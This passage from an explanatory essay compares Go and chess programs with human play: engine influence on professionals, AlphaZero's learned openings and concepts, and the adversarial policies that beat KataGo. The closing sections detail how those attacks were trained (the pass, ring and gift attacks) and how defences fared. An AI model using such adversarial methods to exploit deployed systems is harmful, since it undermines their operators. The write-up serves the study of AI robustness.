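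These tests rule out the crudest copying, but subtler copying could pass some of them. A professional who memorised another program's choice, or KataGo's second choice, would count as differing from KataGo. Players can also adopt an idea, such as leaving a corner early, without memorising any particular position. *The ProfessionAl Go annotation datasEt (PAGE)* (2022) reports that professionals began to imitate the moves engines prefer, most noticeably in the first 50 moves.

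A measure built on KataGo's evaluations may also reward resemblance to KataGo rather than good play. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) partly addresses this concern, using an earlier version of the same kind of measure. The average gap between a player's move and the program's choice was 3.43 for players who won their games and 3.88 for those who lost. The difference is small, but it is in the direction expected if the measure tracks good play, and with almost 500,000 moves in each group it is unlikely to be due to chance.

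The best evidence that the programs caused the improvement comes from players who couldn't use them. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of AI's effect on elite players, describes a study of Go players in the Korean army who had no access to an open-source engine. They did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. Military service might have held them back in other ways, but the review cites a second study that supports the same conclusion. In that study, the quality of play began to rise only after a free engine came out in early 2017, and it rose most among younger players.

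The change looks smaller over a longer period. In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) analysed 118,348 human games from 1600 to 2024, focusing on the first two moves. The mix of openings changed unusually fast in 2018, but the pace returned to its pre-AlphaGo level within a few years. Professionals in the 1930s had changed their openings far more. A map of games based on their first 50 moves also showed no new families of openings after 2016.

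This doesn't contradict Shin and colleagues. The first two moves are too few to include most 3-3 invasions or the point at which a player breaks one off. Beheim's yearly figures also measure how fast play is changing rather than how far it has moved. If all professionals adopted a new opening in 2018 and kept playing it, the figure would jump once and then fall back, even though nobody had returned to the old opening.

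### Shin Jinseo against KataGo

Shin Jinseo drew on what engines had taught him when he beat KataGo 2–1 with two handicap stones in Korea in July 2026. He studies KataGo's suggestions every morning, and Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2026) cites a 2022 Korean Baduk League study that put his agreement with AI moves at 37.5%. That is lower than the roughly 40% that a study by Shin and colleagues found for all professionals since 1950, although it is often cited as evidence of how machine-like he is. The two studies must have counted differently, and neither percentage means much without its method.

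The conditions favoured Shin. He had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Korean agency Yonhap. KataGo also had to stop calculating while he thought, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Guangzhou newspaper's account of the second game. White's compensation was only half a point, so Shin began about 18 points ahead. Morse told Lantz that the organisers had turned down some of the settings that make KataGo play more aggressively in handicap games.

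Shin lost the first game after starting a fight in the centre. In the second, on 19 July, he chose a very large joseki that Chinese players call Mi's flying dagger. It filled much of one corner and left KataGo less room to catch up. By Morse's account, Shin had memorised the correct replies from KataGo itself. The middle game was much harder. Shin said afterwards that at one point he had thought he was losing, but he won by 4.5 points. On 21 July he avoided large fights and won the third game by 11.5 points.

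KataGo may simply have gone into the joseki because it rated the sequence as roughly even. Its evaluation takes no account of how much an opponent has memorised. Morse thinks that KataGo expected the complications to be too difficult for its opponent, but that is doubtful if its handicap settings were turned down, because in ordinary self-play both sides are equally strong and the search looks for the best replies.

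The result was still unexpected. FineArt, another strong program, wins about 90% of its two-stone games against professionals, who get one minute per move. A player with a 10% chance of winning each game would win at least two out of three about 3% of the time, and one with a 20% chance about 10% of the time. Shin's longer thinking time and the limits on KataGo probably raised his chances well above that. The match is therefore weak evidence of how he would do without a handicap, but it shows a human using an engine's own opening knowledge against the engine.

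### Which human games to compare with

Professionals now play some engine moves, so a program's distance from human play depends on when the humans played. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that a program similar to AlphaGo Zero agrees increasingly often with human moves over 300 years of games, with a steep rise since 2017. Human openings had changed greatly before computers played well. Two first-move pairs that dominated Japanese games for hundreds of years have almost vanished. Beheim remarks that AlphaGo's play would have been revolutionary to players in 1916 and totally alien to those of the feudal era, but was not necessarily revolutionary to players in 2016.

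Move 37 illustrates the size of the effect. In that position, the KL divergence between a recent KataGo network's prior and that of AlphaGo's human-trained network was at least 1.74. If a network trained on human games from the 2020s gave the move a probability of 5% (an invented figure) instead of 0.01%, the same calculation would give a lower limit of only 0.23. The drop would come entirely from changes in human play, since KataGo's policy would be the same.

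DeepMind's comparison of the two networks has the same limitation, because the professionals in its test games had not yet studied with strong programs. On games from 2025, the self-play network would probably predict more moves correctly and the network trained on old amateur games fewer, and the self-play network might even be the more accurate of the two.

How far humans have moved toward AI play also depends on the measure. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) calculates how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depend on each other in professional games from 1980 to 2026. By this measure, players since 2016 are closer to the engine Leela Zero than earlier players were. But this interdependence began rising around 2008, years before AlphaGo, so strong programs can't be the only cause. The distance between one stone and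 the next gives little evidence of a shift toward the engine. Leela Zero was already close to human values, and modern professionals play slightly nearer to the previous stone than their predecessors did.

Games from before 2016 are the right comparison for measuring how far self-play departed from what people had worked out by themselves. More recent games contain engine ideas, so a network that imitates them learns indirectly from engines. Recent games are better for predicting what would surprise a player today. KataGo's developers have trained a network that can serve both purposes, since it predicts human moves for a given playing strength and era (Carlson, 2026, *Matilda*). Given the position before move 37, it could estimate how likely a strong player was to choose the move in 2015 and how likely one is to choose it now.

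## AlphaZero's chess openings compared with human theory

Chess openings allow a more direct comparison with human play than AlphaGo's move 37 did, because every game starts from the same position and the ChessBase database has records going back to a 1475 game in Valencia. For the first few moves, researchers can count how often people played each move and compare those frequencies with the probabilities in a program's policy.

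In the opening, both players bring out their pieces, compete for the centre and get their kings to safety. Players have named hundreds of opening sequences and argue about which ones favour White or Black. They call their accumulated verdicts theory, which, like joseki, rests on expert consensus and changes over time.

Chess notation labels the columns of the board a to h from White's left and the rows 1 to 8 from White's side. "1. e4" means White begins by moving the pawn in front of the king two squares forward, to e4. A capital letter stands for a piece, such as B for a bishop or N for a knight, and three dots mark a move by Black. White has 20 possible first moves.

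AlphaZero learned chess by self-play, in nearly the same way as AlphaGo Zero learned Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) compares it with Stockfish, a leading program that evaluated positions with features designed by human experts. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. Once fully trained, it played Stockfish 100 times, winning 28 games and drawing the rest.

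### Which openings self-play reached

Silver and colleagues examined the 12 openings played more than 100,000 times each in an online database of human games. AlphaZero discovered all of them in self-play and played them frequently. It also beat Stockfish convincingly in 100-game matches from each of these openings, so its strength did not depend on playing a few favourite openings.

Rediscovering a long opening is stronger evidence of learning than rediscovering a short one. Random play reaches an opening defined only by White's first move in 5% of games, but it would reach the Ruy Lopez, which takes five particular moves (1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5), about once in ten million games. A program that often plays an opening this long must have learned to propose most of its moves.

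McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, tracked the network's prior for individual moves, without search, over one million training steps. The prior stayed roughly uniform for the first 25,000 steps, then shifted towards 1. d4 and 1. e4 within about 30,000 steps. After 1. e4 e5, the prior rose for both 2. d4 and 2. Nf3, but it fell for 2. d4 almost as quickly, leaving 2. Nf3 as the preferred move, as it is among strong human players.

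Black's replies to 1. e4 changed just as fast. The four main human defences, 1...c5, 1...c6, 1...e5 and 1...e6, began with 20% of the probability, because all twenty possible moves started out equally likely, and had about 80% by step 60,000. Late in training, the prior shifted towards 1. d4 for White. McGrath and colleagues warn against reading much into this shift, because the training games were quick and included deliberate randomness.

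### Narrowing and widening

To compare the variety of first moves, McGrath and colleagues used entropy,

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a),

where p(a) is the share of move a. It is zero if everyone plays the same move and 4.32 bits if all 20 moves are equally common. The last column of the table converts each entropy into the number of equally likely moves that would produce it, which is 2 to the power H.

| Source of first moves | Entropy in bits | Equivalent number of moves |
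|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, untrained | 4.32 | 20 |
| AlphaZero after one million steps, average of three runs | 2.86 | 7.3 |
| Human games, 1400–1800 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| Top human games, end of the 20th century | 1.87 | 3.7 |

AlphaZero narrowed its choices as it learned, while people widened theirs, but their different starting points limit what this contrast shows. AlphaZero began at maximum entropy, so its entropy could only fall, whereas people began close to the minimum. Their early entropy of 0.33 bits means that at least 94% of the early games opened with 1. e4, which left little room for further narrowing. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of the same study, reports that the early human figure rests on only 135 games.

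The final entropies are easier to compare, and AlphaZero's is higher. McGrath and colleagues interpret this as more diverse play, but some of the diversity probably comes from the training method. As in Go, the network learned from searches with noise at the root and from games with randomly drawn early moves. A policy that divides its probability equally among four first moves has an entropy of 2 bits. If noise spreads a sixth of that probability evenly over all 20 legal moves, the entropy rises to about 2.8 bits, almost AlphaZero's figure. The trained program may therefore have had no more serious candidate first moves than modern grandmasters do.

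### Human concepts inside the network

The standard openings appeared at about the time when the network learned what makes them good. To find out when that was, McGrath and colleagues trained probes, simple formulas that predict a human concept from the network's activations, the numbers that each layer computes for a position. Their concepts included parts of Stockfish's evaluation, such as king safety, and 116 of their own, such as whether a player still has both bishops. For a concept with value c and activations z, the probe is a weighted sum w · z + b, with weights that minimise

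average of (w · z + b − c)² + λ Σ |w|.

The second term pushes most of the weights to zero, so the probe relies on a small part of the layer. The researchers used a similar formula for yes-or-no concepts. They fitted a separate probe for each concept, layer and stage of training, on up to 100,000 positions from human games, and tested it on 30,000 others.

For many concepts, the probes did poorly until around step 32,000 and then improved quickly. By step 64,000, a probe halfway through the network could explain more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. The researchers also predicted AlphaZero's value estimates from human concepts. Material, the total worth of each side's pieces, became important between steps 10,000 and 30,000, while king safety and mobility became more important mainly after step 32,000. By step 128,000, the network's piece values roughly matched those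 in chess books.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the study, reached a similar view by reviewing matches between successive versions before he saw the other results. The version from step 32,000 had beaten the one from step 16,000 in all 100 games, and Kramnik attributed this to the earlier version's crude understanding of material.

A successful probe shows that a simple formula can recover a concept from the activations, but not that the network uses the concept to choose moves. Probes for several pawn concepts failed almost entirely, and Stockfish's material score became harder to predict from the later layers after training step 100,000. AlphaZero thus learned much of what people know about chess without seeing human games, but then seems to have moved away from some of it.

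### Four runs and two answers to the Ruy Lopez

In the Ruy Lopez, Black's two main third moves are 3...a6 and 3...Nf6, the Berlin Defence. Players long considered the Berlin slightly worse. Kramnik championed it at the top level, and many players now rate the two moves as equal. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times with different random starting weights and compared the final priors.

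| Training run | 3...a6 | 3...Nf6 (Berlin) | 3...Bc5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 89.2% | 5.5% | 0.7% |
| Run 2 | 2.0% | 92.8% | 0.8% |
| Run 3 | 4.6% | 88.9% | 1.3% |
| Run 4 | 85.8% | 7.7% | 1.3% |

Two runs settled on the older human preference and two on the newer one. As with joseki of equal value, self-play does not correct a preference that arose by chance. With all other replies grouped together, the KL divergence of run 2 from run 1 is at least 2.5, which exceeds the lower bound of 1.74 calculated earlier for the gap between KataGo and AlphaGo's human-trained prior at move 37. Both positions are extreme examples, but two copies of the same program, trained in the same way, can evidently differ greatly without any difference in knowledge. A large divergence from human play at a single position is therefore weak evidence of superior knowledge.

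How much AlphaZero's openings differ from human ones also depends on the length of the sequences compared. For a run that preferred the Berlin, McGrath and colleagues listed the prior's four most likely continuations over the next six half-moves and grandmasters' six most common ones. The lists had no line in common. With about 25 legal moves at each turn, there are some 244 million such lines, and one different move prevents a match. AlphaZero could thus agree with people about which openings are worth playing and still differ from them within a few moves.

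### Extracting concepts that human games lack

Probes for human concepts can't find ideas that people don't have. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for such ideas without starting from a list. They took positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. In each position they ran a tree search and compared the line it preferred with inferior lines from the same search. They then looked for a vector v with

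v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the preferred and inferior lines. Among the vectors that satisfied this, they chose the one with the smallest sum of absolute weights. Such a vector represents something that the preferred plan increases. For plans that prevent something, they reversed the inequality.

Most of the resulting vectors were of little use, so the researchers applied two filters. The first tested whether another network could learn the concept. For each concept, they collected positions that illustrated it. They then chose a student network, the latest version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of those positions. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

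The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers fed positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmaster games through the network, and found the main directions in which the activations varied in each set. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed its vector more accurately than the same number of directions from the grandmaster games, for every number of directions they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2% of the original concepts survived both filters.

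A concept can pass the novelty filter even if it occurs in human games, as long as AlphaZero's games express it better, so "absent from human games" somewhat overstates the result. The overall difference between the two sets of games was also modest. In one of the two layers the researchers searched, the activations spanned 8,269 dimensions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human ones. AlphaZero's network produced both sets of activations, and it may represent positions in more detail when they resemble those it trained on. Comparing grandmaster games from two periods in the same way would show how large a gap can arise between groups of human players.

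Passing the first filter is weak evidence that an idea is novel. In the published examples, the student came from training step 16,000, a stage at which Kramnik found the understanding of material crude. Many ideas that are new to such a player would be familiar to any grandmaster.

### Four grandmasters and their puzzles

Schut and colleagues then tested whether people could learn the concepts. The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) thanks the participants by name: Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

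| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

According to the first total, some of the world's best players chose AlphaZero's move a quarter of the time. By comparison, the Maia networks, which imitate ordinary online players, matched just over half of such players' moves in the tests by Jacob and colleagues. The 25% is a direct measure of how far AlphaZero's play is from that of top humans, but it is unrepresentative because the researchers had picked positions in which AlphaZero's move was hard to find. Agreement would surely be higher on ordinary positions, many of which have an obvious move.

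All four grandmasters improved. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small. If each of the 13 concepts counts as one observation, whole-number changes with this pattern have a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would still be more than two and a half times the error, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

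It is less clear what the grandmasters learned. After seeing a dozen surprising solutions, a player might look harder for surprising moves without understanding any particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely for players who search for unobvious ideas all the time. A control group that studied puzzles on different concepts could have settled this. The scoring may also have missed some learning, because according to the preprint, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

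### Whether unfamiliar means incomprehensible

One puzzle shows an unfamiliar plan that makes sense once explained. The grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, and retreated to e3 when Black attacked it with a pawn move to h6. That pawn move left Black's king slightly exposed. In one continuation, White could then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade, and come out better. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on its original square.

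Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas in chess. The new idea was to use a small provocation to prepare a sacrifice whose benefits would come only much later. The bishop move was hard to find, but humans could understand it. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called it clever and correctly explained what it achieved.

Schut and colleagues use AlphaGo's move 37 as their main example of knowledge that only a machine had. But Silver has since described the idea as part of Go knowledge, so people could evidently learn it once they saw it.

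An idea can also be rare because people know it and think it inferior. The Berlin Defence was rare in top-level chess for this reason until Kramnik changed players' minds, long before AlphaZero existed. People may also avoid a good move for sensible reasons. A grandmaster with an advantage often simplifies the position, because complications invite mistakes and a long game is tiring. AlphaZero trained against an equally strong opponent and got no extra reward for winning sooner, so its training gave it no incentive to simplify. A move that is best for AlphaZero may be a poor choice for a player who calculates less accurately.

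The experiment can't show that people could understand everything AlphaZero has learned, though. The researchers had kept only the small share of concepts that passed the teaching test, and their method could find only concepts that correspond to a single direction in the activations. More complicated concepts might be harder to teach or impossible to break down into lessons.

### The advance of the rook's pawn

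AlphaZero's best-known habit in chess is to push its rook's pawns, the ones at the edges of the board, with moves such as a4 and h4. Schut and colleagues credit this observation to Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan, who studied the program's games for their book *Game Changer* (2019). Beginners learn to control the centre, develop their pieces and protect the king. Advancing a rook's pawn doesn't help control the centre or develop pieces, and it can make the king harder to protect if the king has castled behind that pawn. But it gains space and can break up the opponent's pawns.

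The grandmaster study includes two examples that the researchers assigned to the same concept. In the first, White was a pawn down, but Black's pieces were passive. AlphaZero planned to advance the pawns in front of its own king, starting with g4 and then the h-pawn, rather than hurry to win the pawn back. The grandmaster also chose g4 but missed a quiet queen move that supported the slow advance. After seeing the full plan, the grandmaster found it convincing and noted that "White is not in a hurry".

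In the second example, after the study phase, AlphaZero pushed the pawn on the other edge from a4 to a5 and a6 to weaken Black's pawns. The same grandmaster considered a4 but rejected it because Black's rook could move to c5 and keep the extra material. AlphaZero judged the rook badly placed there. The grandmaster had understood the plan in one case but did not recognise it when it applied again.

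The evidence that top players have adopted the rook's pawn advance from AlphaZero is weaker than the evidence for engine-inspired openings in Go. Schut and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by González-Díaz and Palacios-Huerta, *AlphaZero ideas*, on whether players have taken up its ideas, and describe the question as preliminary. Even a clear rise in such advances would be hard to attribute to AlphaZero, because players routinely prepare with engines, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design, spread the same style. Professionals also had strong engines many years before AlphaZero, so chess has no equivalent of the Korean army comparison between Go players with and without engine access.

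## Adversarial policies that beat the strongest Go programs

AlphaGo, AlphaZero and KataGo were all very strong and all played moves that surprised people, but a program can play strange moves without being strong in general. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program that plays moves no expert would choose. It won 97% of its games against KataGo running at settings far above human level, but it loses to beginners.

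The program is an adversarial policy, trained to beat one fixed opponent, called the victim. The victim was a KataGo network from June 2022, the strongest with a reliable rating at the time. Wang and colleagues estimate that without search, this network played about as well as a top-100 European player, and that with at least 128 search visits per move, it played better than any human.

### Training against a frozen opponent

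The researchers assumed that an attacker can run the victim's network on any position and read its outputs, but can't see its weights. Anyone with a copy of a program can do at least this much. The victim's weights were frozen, so it didn't learn from its losses.

The adversary used KataGo's general design and started from random weights. It trained on games against KataGo, but only on positions from its own turns, because learning from KataGo's moves would have taught it to play like KataGo.

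The adversary's tree search also sampled the victim's replies from the victim's own policy network, whereas an ordinary search looks for the opponent's best reply. Suppose a move sets a trap, and the victim's network gives 90% probability to a reply that loses for the victim and 10% to one that wins. An ordinary search would concentrate on the winning reply and reject the trap. The adversary's search follows the losing reply nine times out of ten, so the trap's average value for the adversary is about 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8.

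This method predicts the moves of a victim that doesn't search. To predict exactly, the adversary would have to run the victim's full search at each of the victim's turns in its own tree, which multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits. Wang and colleagues mostly used the simpler method. It worked so well against the finished adversary's victims that exact prediction brought no improvement in the range they had the compute to test.

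An adversary that starts as a random network loses almost every game against KataGo and would learn little from wins alone. The researchers therefore started the adversary against an early, weak KataGo network without search and moved on to a later network whenever it won more than half of its games. Once the adversary reached the June 2022 network, they gave the victim 2 visits per move, then 4, then 8, and so on up to 131,072. KataGo's design also helped the adversary learn from lost games, because its networks learn to predict details such as who will own each point of the board.

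The whole process took about 2,223 GPU-days (days of work by one Nvidia V100 processor). Wang and colleagues estimated this at 14% of the computation used to train the victim, KataGo, but they used a lower bound for KataGo's training. In a follow-up, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues, an overlapping team, estimated KataGo's training more carefully and arrived at 10%. The adversary's network also has only 1 million weights, compared with the victim's 47 million.

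### The pass attack and the scoring rules

The first adversary this method produced won with a much simpler trick. KataGo played under a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, which count a player's stones plus the empty areas bordered only by those stones. Human players remove dead stones before counting, but under Tromp-Taylor rules those stones stay on the board, so a few hopeless enemy stones inside a large territory can stop its empty points from counting.

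The adversary secured one corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo could easily have captured them. KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended with the adversary ahead on points. The adversary trained for 20 GPU-days, 0.13% of KataGo's training compute, and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's network playing without search.

KataGo would have won these games easily under human rules, but its evaluation was wrong under the rules it had been given. Wang and colleagues had switched off the settings that make KataGo follow human customs, and it had trained on the rules used in these games at least as often as on any others. In a sample of 250 games, its value network put its chance of winning above 99.5% after its final move, although it won only three of them. On average, it predicted a 135-point win one move before losing by 86.

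A small amount of search largely defeated the attack, though. When KataGo searched with 8 visits, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%, or 88% if it predicted KataGo's search exactly. With 16 visits, even the adversary that predicted the search exactly won only 8% of games.

To find a more interesting attack, the researchers hard-coded a rule that forbids KataGo to pass while it has any legal move outside territory that is permanently its own. The patched program won all 1,600 test games against the pass adversary. In a cruder test, a network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, playing without search, lost every game to a program that placed stones at random, but lost none with the ban on passing.

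The ban on passing created a new weakness. In a position called a seki, two opposing groups share their last liberties, and whoever plays there first loses stones, so both players should leave it alone. A program that isn't allowed to pass eventually has to play there. The researchers trained another adversary, starting from an early KataGo network, and it won games this way.

### The ring

Training a new adversary against the patched KataGo produced the cyclic attack, named after the ring-shaped group that KataGo builds. The attack wins by capturing stones, so it doesn't depend on the patch or the details of scoring.

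The attack begins with a small group of the adversary's stones in an area where KataGo is strong. KataGo surrounds the group with stones that join into a closed ring, and the adversary then surrounds the ring from outside. The ring has no safe eyes in the middle because the adversary's stones are there, so if the adversary fills the ring's last liberties, KataGo loses all of it. KataGo usually has plenty of time to prevent this. The simplest defence is to capture the small group inside, which has few liberties and cannot escape.

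Wang and colleagues analysed one game move by move, in which KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move. By move 9 KataGo rated its chances above 90%, and a strong human would have agreed. At move 20 the adversary began a small, square group in one quarter of the board that looked dead by normal standards. Elsewhere it played mostly on the second and third lines and left the centre to Black, although players say that the second line brings only defeat. From move 74 it spent more than 100 moves surrounding the ring of Black stones around this group. Until move 189 Black could have saved the ring with a straightforward move that someone who had played for a few months might find. Black played elsewhere, and the remaining 109 moves did not change the outcome.

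In a typical game, KataGo's estimated win probability stays above 99% for most of the game and collapses shortly before the capture, often just one move before. Games also tend to end with large margins. The project's web page *Cyclic attack* shows ten games at 4,096 visits, of which the adversary won eight, by between 47.5 and 133.5 points, and lost two, by 155.5 and 231.5. The adversary gives up most of the board to set the trap, so it loses heavily if the ring survives.

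### How far search helps

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

In these results, KataGo played without the ban on passing, and the adversary used 600 visits throughout. The last figure comes from only fifty games, so its margin of error is wide, roughly 58% to 84%, but the whole range is above half. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

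More search makes KataGo harder to beat. A Go expert on the team took ten games that KataGo had lost to an earlier version of the adversary and found the last position in each from which KataGo could still have won. KataGo had chosen a losing move in all ten positions with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight.

The finished adversary partly made up for this by setting its traps further ahead. In 25 of its wins against 10 million visits, the ring could no longer be saved, on average, 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 moves in the earlier version's wins against less search. Two extra moves matter because a search divides its visits according to the prior while every continuation looks equally good. As a rough calculation, if the prior gives each correct move in a line 10%, one simulation in 1,000 follows a line of three moves, but only one in 100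 million follows a line of eight. Until the search reaches the capture, it averages value estimates that all contain the same error. Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions from games played at 1 million, and it still chose a losing move every time.

### Other programs and human players

The adversary had trained only against KataGo, and its search still predicted KataGo's replies when it played other programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, both set to play above human level. These win rates are low, but the best human players hardly ever win such games.

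People transferred the attack far more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the KGS server, a KataGo bot run by someone else. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, and beat the KGS bot after giving it a nine-stone handicap. By comparison, Shin Jinseo needed a two-stone handicap to beat KataGo by ordinary means in 2026. Others have since used the ring attack against ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai.

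The adversary is a weak player. A Go novice on the research team beat it by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White. The public also played it on KGS for a month, and after more than 2,300 games it ranked around 17 kyu, about the level of a beginner who knows the basics. It modelled its human opponents as KataGo, which put it at some disadvantage. Wang and colleagues doubt that an accurate model would have changed much, because the attack worked badly against some other versions of KataGo.

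Elo ratings cannot represent this circular pattern of wins. A win rate of 97.3% corresponds to a lead of 623 Elo points. Tseng and colleagues estimate the victim's rating at about 5,120 with 4,096 visits, on a scale where no human had ever exceeded 3,877. The adversary's implied rating is therefore near 5,750, almost 1,900 points above the human record, yet a novice can beat it.

### Why KataGo misjudges the ring

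At the time, KataGo used a convolutional network, which passes information between neighbouring points layer by layer. To judge a long group, the network has to collect facts such as the number of liberties along the chain of stones. Wu, KataGo's main developer, suggested to Wang and colleagues that in a ring this information travels back to its starting point and the network counts it again, so it greatly overestimates the ring's liberties.

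In a comment on the LessWrong post *Go has been un-solved*, someone who appears to be Wu said they were over 70% confident in this type of explanation. The simple way of counting would work in more than 99.9% of cases, so training would have done little to replace it with a more complicated one that also handles rings.

Small changes to a position support the idea that the shape itself causes the error. When Wang and colleagues swapped the colour of one or two stones, breaking the ring without making any group safer or weaker, KataGo's evaluation changed sharply. A few channels in the network's 26th layer responded strongly to whether the ring was closed, and the same channels changed most after KataGo trained on ring positions.

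Convolution isn't necessary for the error. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program on a vision transformer, in which any part of the board can exchange information directly with any other. On an 11-by-11 board, they built a position with a ring that Black was winning. With 512 visits, the program gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. After they swapped one stone to break the ring, it gave White 1.7%. Self-play training, or deep learning more generally, remains a likely cause, but the experiments don't separate the two.

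### Three attempts at a defence

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started about 0.08%, and later a few tenths of a percent, of its self-play games from hand-made ring positions. Against the May 2023 network, the original adversary won 5.9% of games when KataGo played without search and none of 400 when it used 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues continued the adversary's training against the improved networks. Still using a ring, it recovered to a 47% win rate at 4,096 visits, but its win rate against the June 2022 network fell from 97% to 56%.

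Tseng and colleagues attacked later networks. Their first new attack, against the network of December 2023, leads KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, without using a ring. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but the rules forbid this because it would repeat an earlier position of the whole board. Meanwhile, a dead group of the adversary's comes back to life. This "gift" attack won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, but its win rate fell steeply beyond about 1,000. KataGo's network has an input that marks moves forbidden by the repetition rule, and KataGo would gain nothing from the gift even if the rule didn't exist.

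KataGo's developers added positions from these attacks to the training data in February 2024. By May, the gift attack won none of 200 games at 512 visits, and the cyclic attack won 3%, down from 65% against the December network at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which builds a larger, oblong ring. It won 56% of its games against the May network at 65,536 visits. Adapting it from an existing adversary took 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the compute KataGo's developers had used to train the victim by then.

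Hand-made positions cover only the variations that somebody has thought of. For the second defence, the researchers trained an adversary and a victim in turn against each other for nine rounds, starting from the original pair. In each defensive round, the victim played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. With enough search, it learned to beat every earlier adversary. It lost 66% of its games against the network it had started from, but it remained far stronger than any human.

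A tenth attack, trained against the victim from the ninth round, still beat it in 42% of games at 65,536 visits. The shapes inside the ring had changed over the rounds, but a person who knew how to answer one version could answer all of them. A separate adversary that had never played the intermediate victims also formed a ring. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so this defence did make the victim harder to attack at high visit counts.

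The third defence, a vision transformer, reached roughly the level of the best humans with 32,768 visits and won two of three games against professionals. It lost the other after misplaying Mi's flying dagger, the joseki that Shin later used against KataGo. KataGo had learned the sequence from positions that its developers added by hand, which were not part of the transformer's training.

| Victim | Visits | Attack | Adversary's wins | Adversary's computation as a share of the victim's |
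|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | Gift | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | Ring | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | Ring | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | 65,536 | Ring | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | Ring | 78% | 467% |

The attack in the last row is the least impressive, because training the adversary used far more compute than training the victim, counting the training of the original adversary it started from. However, that original adversary already won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits without further training, and Pelrine beat the transformer with a ring at 65,536 visits.

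Defending against any one attack took little compute. Over the nine rounds, the victim's training took 282 GPU-days and the adversary's took 5,114. Tseng and colleagues infer that a program might become safe if it trained on a large enough collection of attacks, and that the main obstacle is the compute needed to find them. They also suggest training methods that keep a varied population of opponents. Neither idea has been fully tested in Go.

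### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo has changed a good deal since the May 2024 network, most visibly by switching to transformers. According to the 2026 release notes for KataGo version 1.16.5, the public training run is still improving. AI Sensei, a company that sells game analysis, reports in *Transformers are here* much stronger results at nearly the same speed, with fewer misreadings of complicated fights.

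These improvements are in ordinary positions, and neither source mentions rings. The vision transformer experiment makes it unlikely that the new design fixes the weakness by itself, although that program was much smaller and weaker than today's KataGo, and a deeper network might behave differently. Past results suggest that the new networks would withstand all the published attacks but lose to an adversary trained specifically against them. Shin's victories aren't evidence either way, since he won by ordinary play.

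### The value network as a proxy for winning

Tree search chooses moves that lead to positions the value network rates highly. These ratings estimate the program's chance of winning, and they usually match actual results because training compares the two over millions of self-play games. However, training covers only positions that occur in those games.

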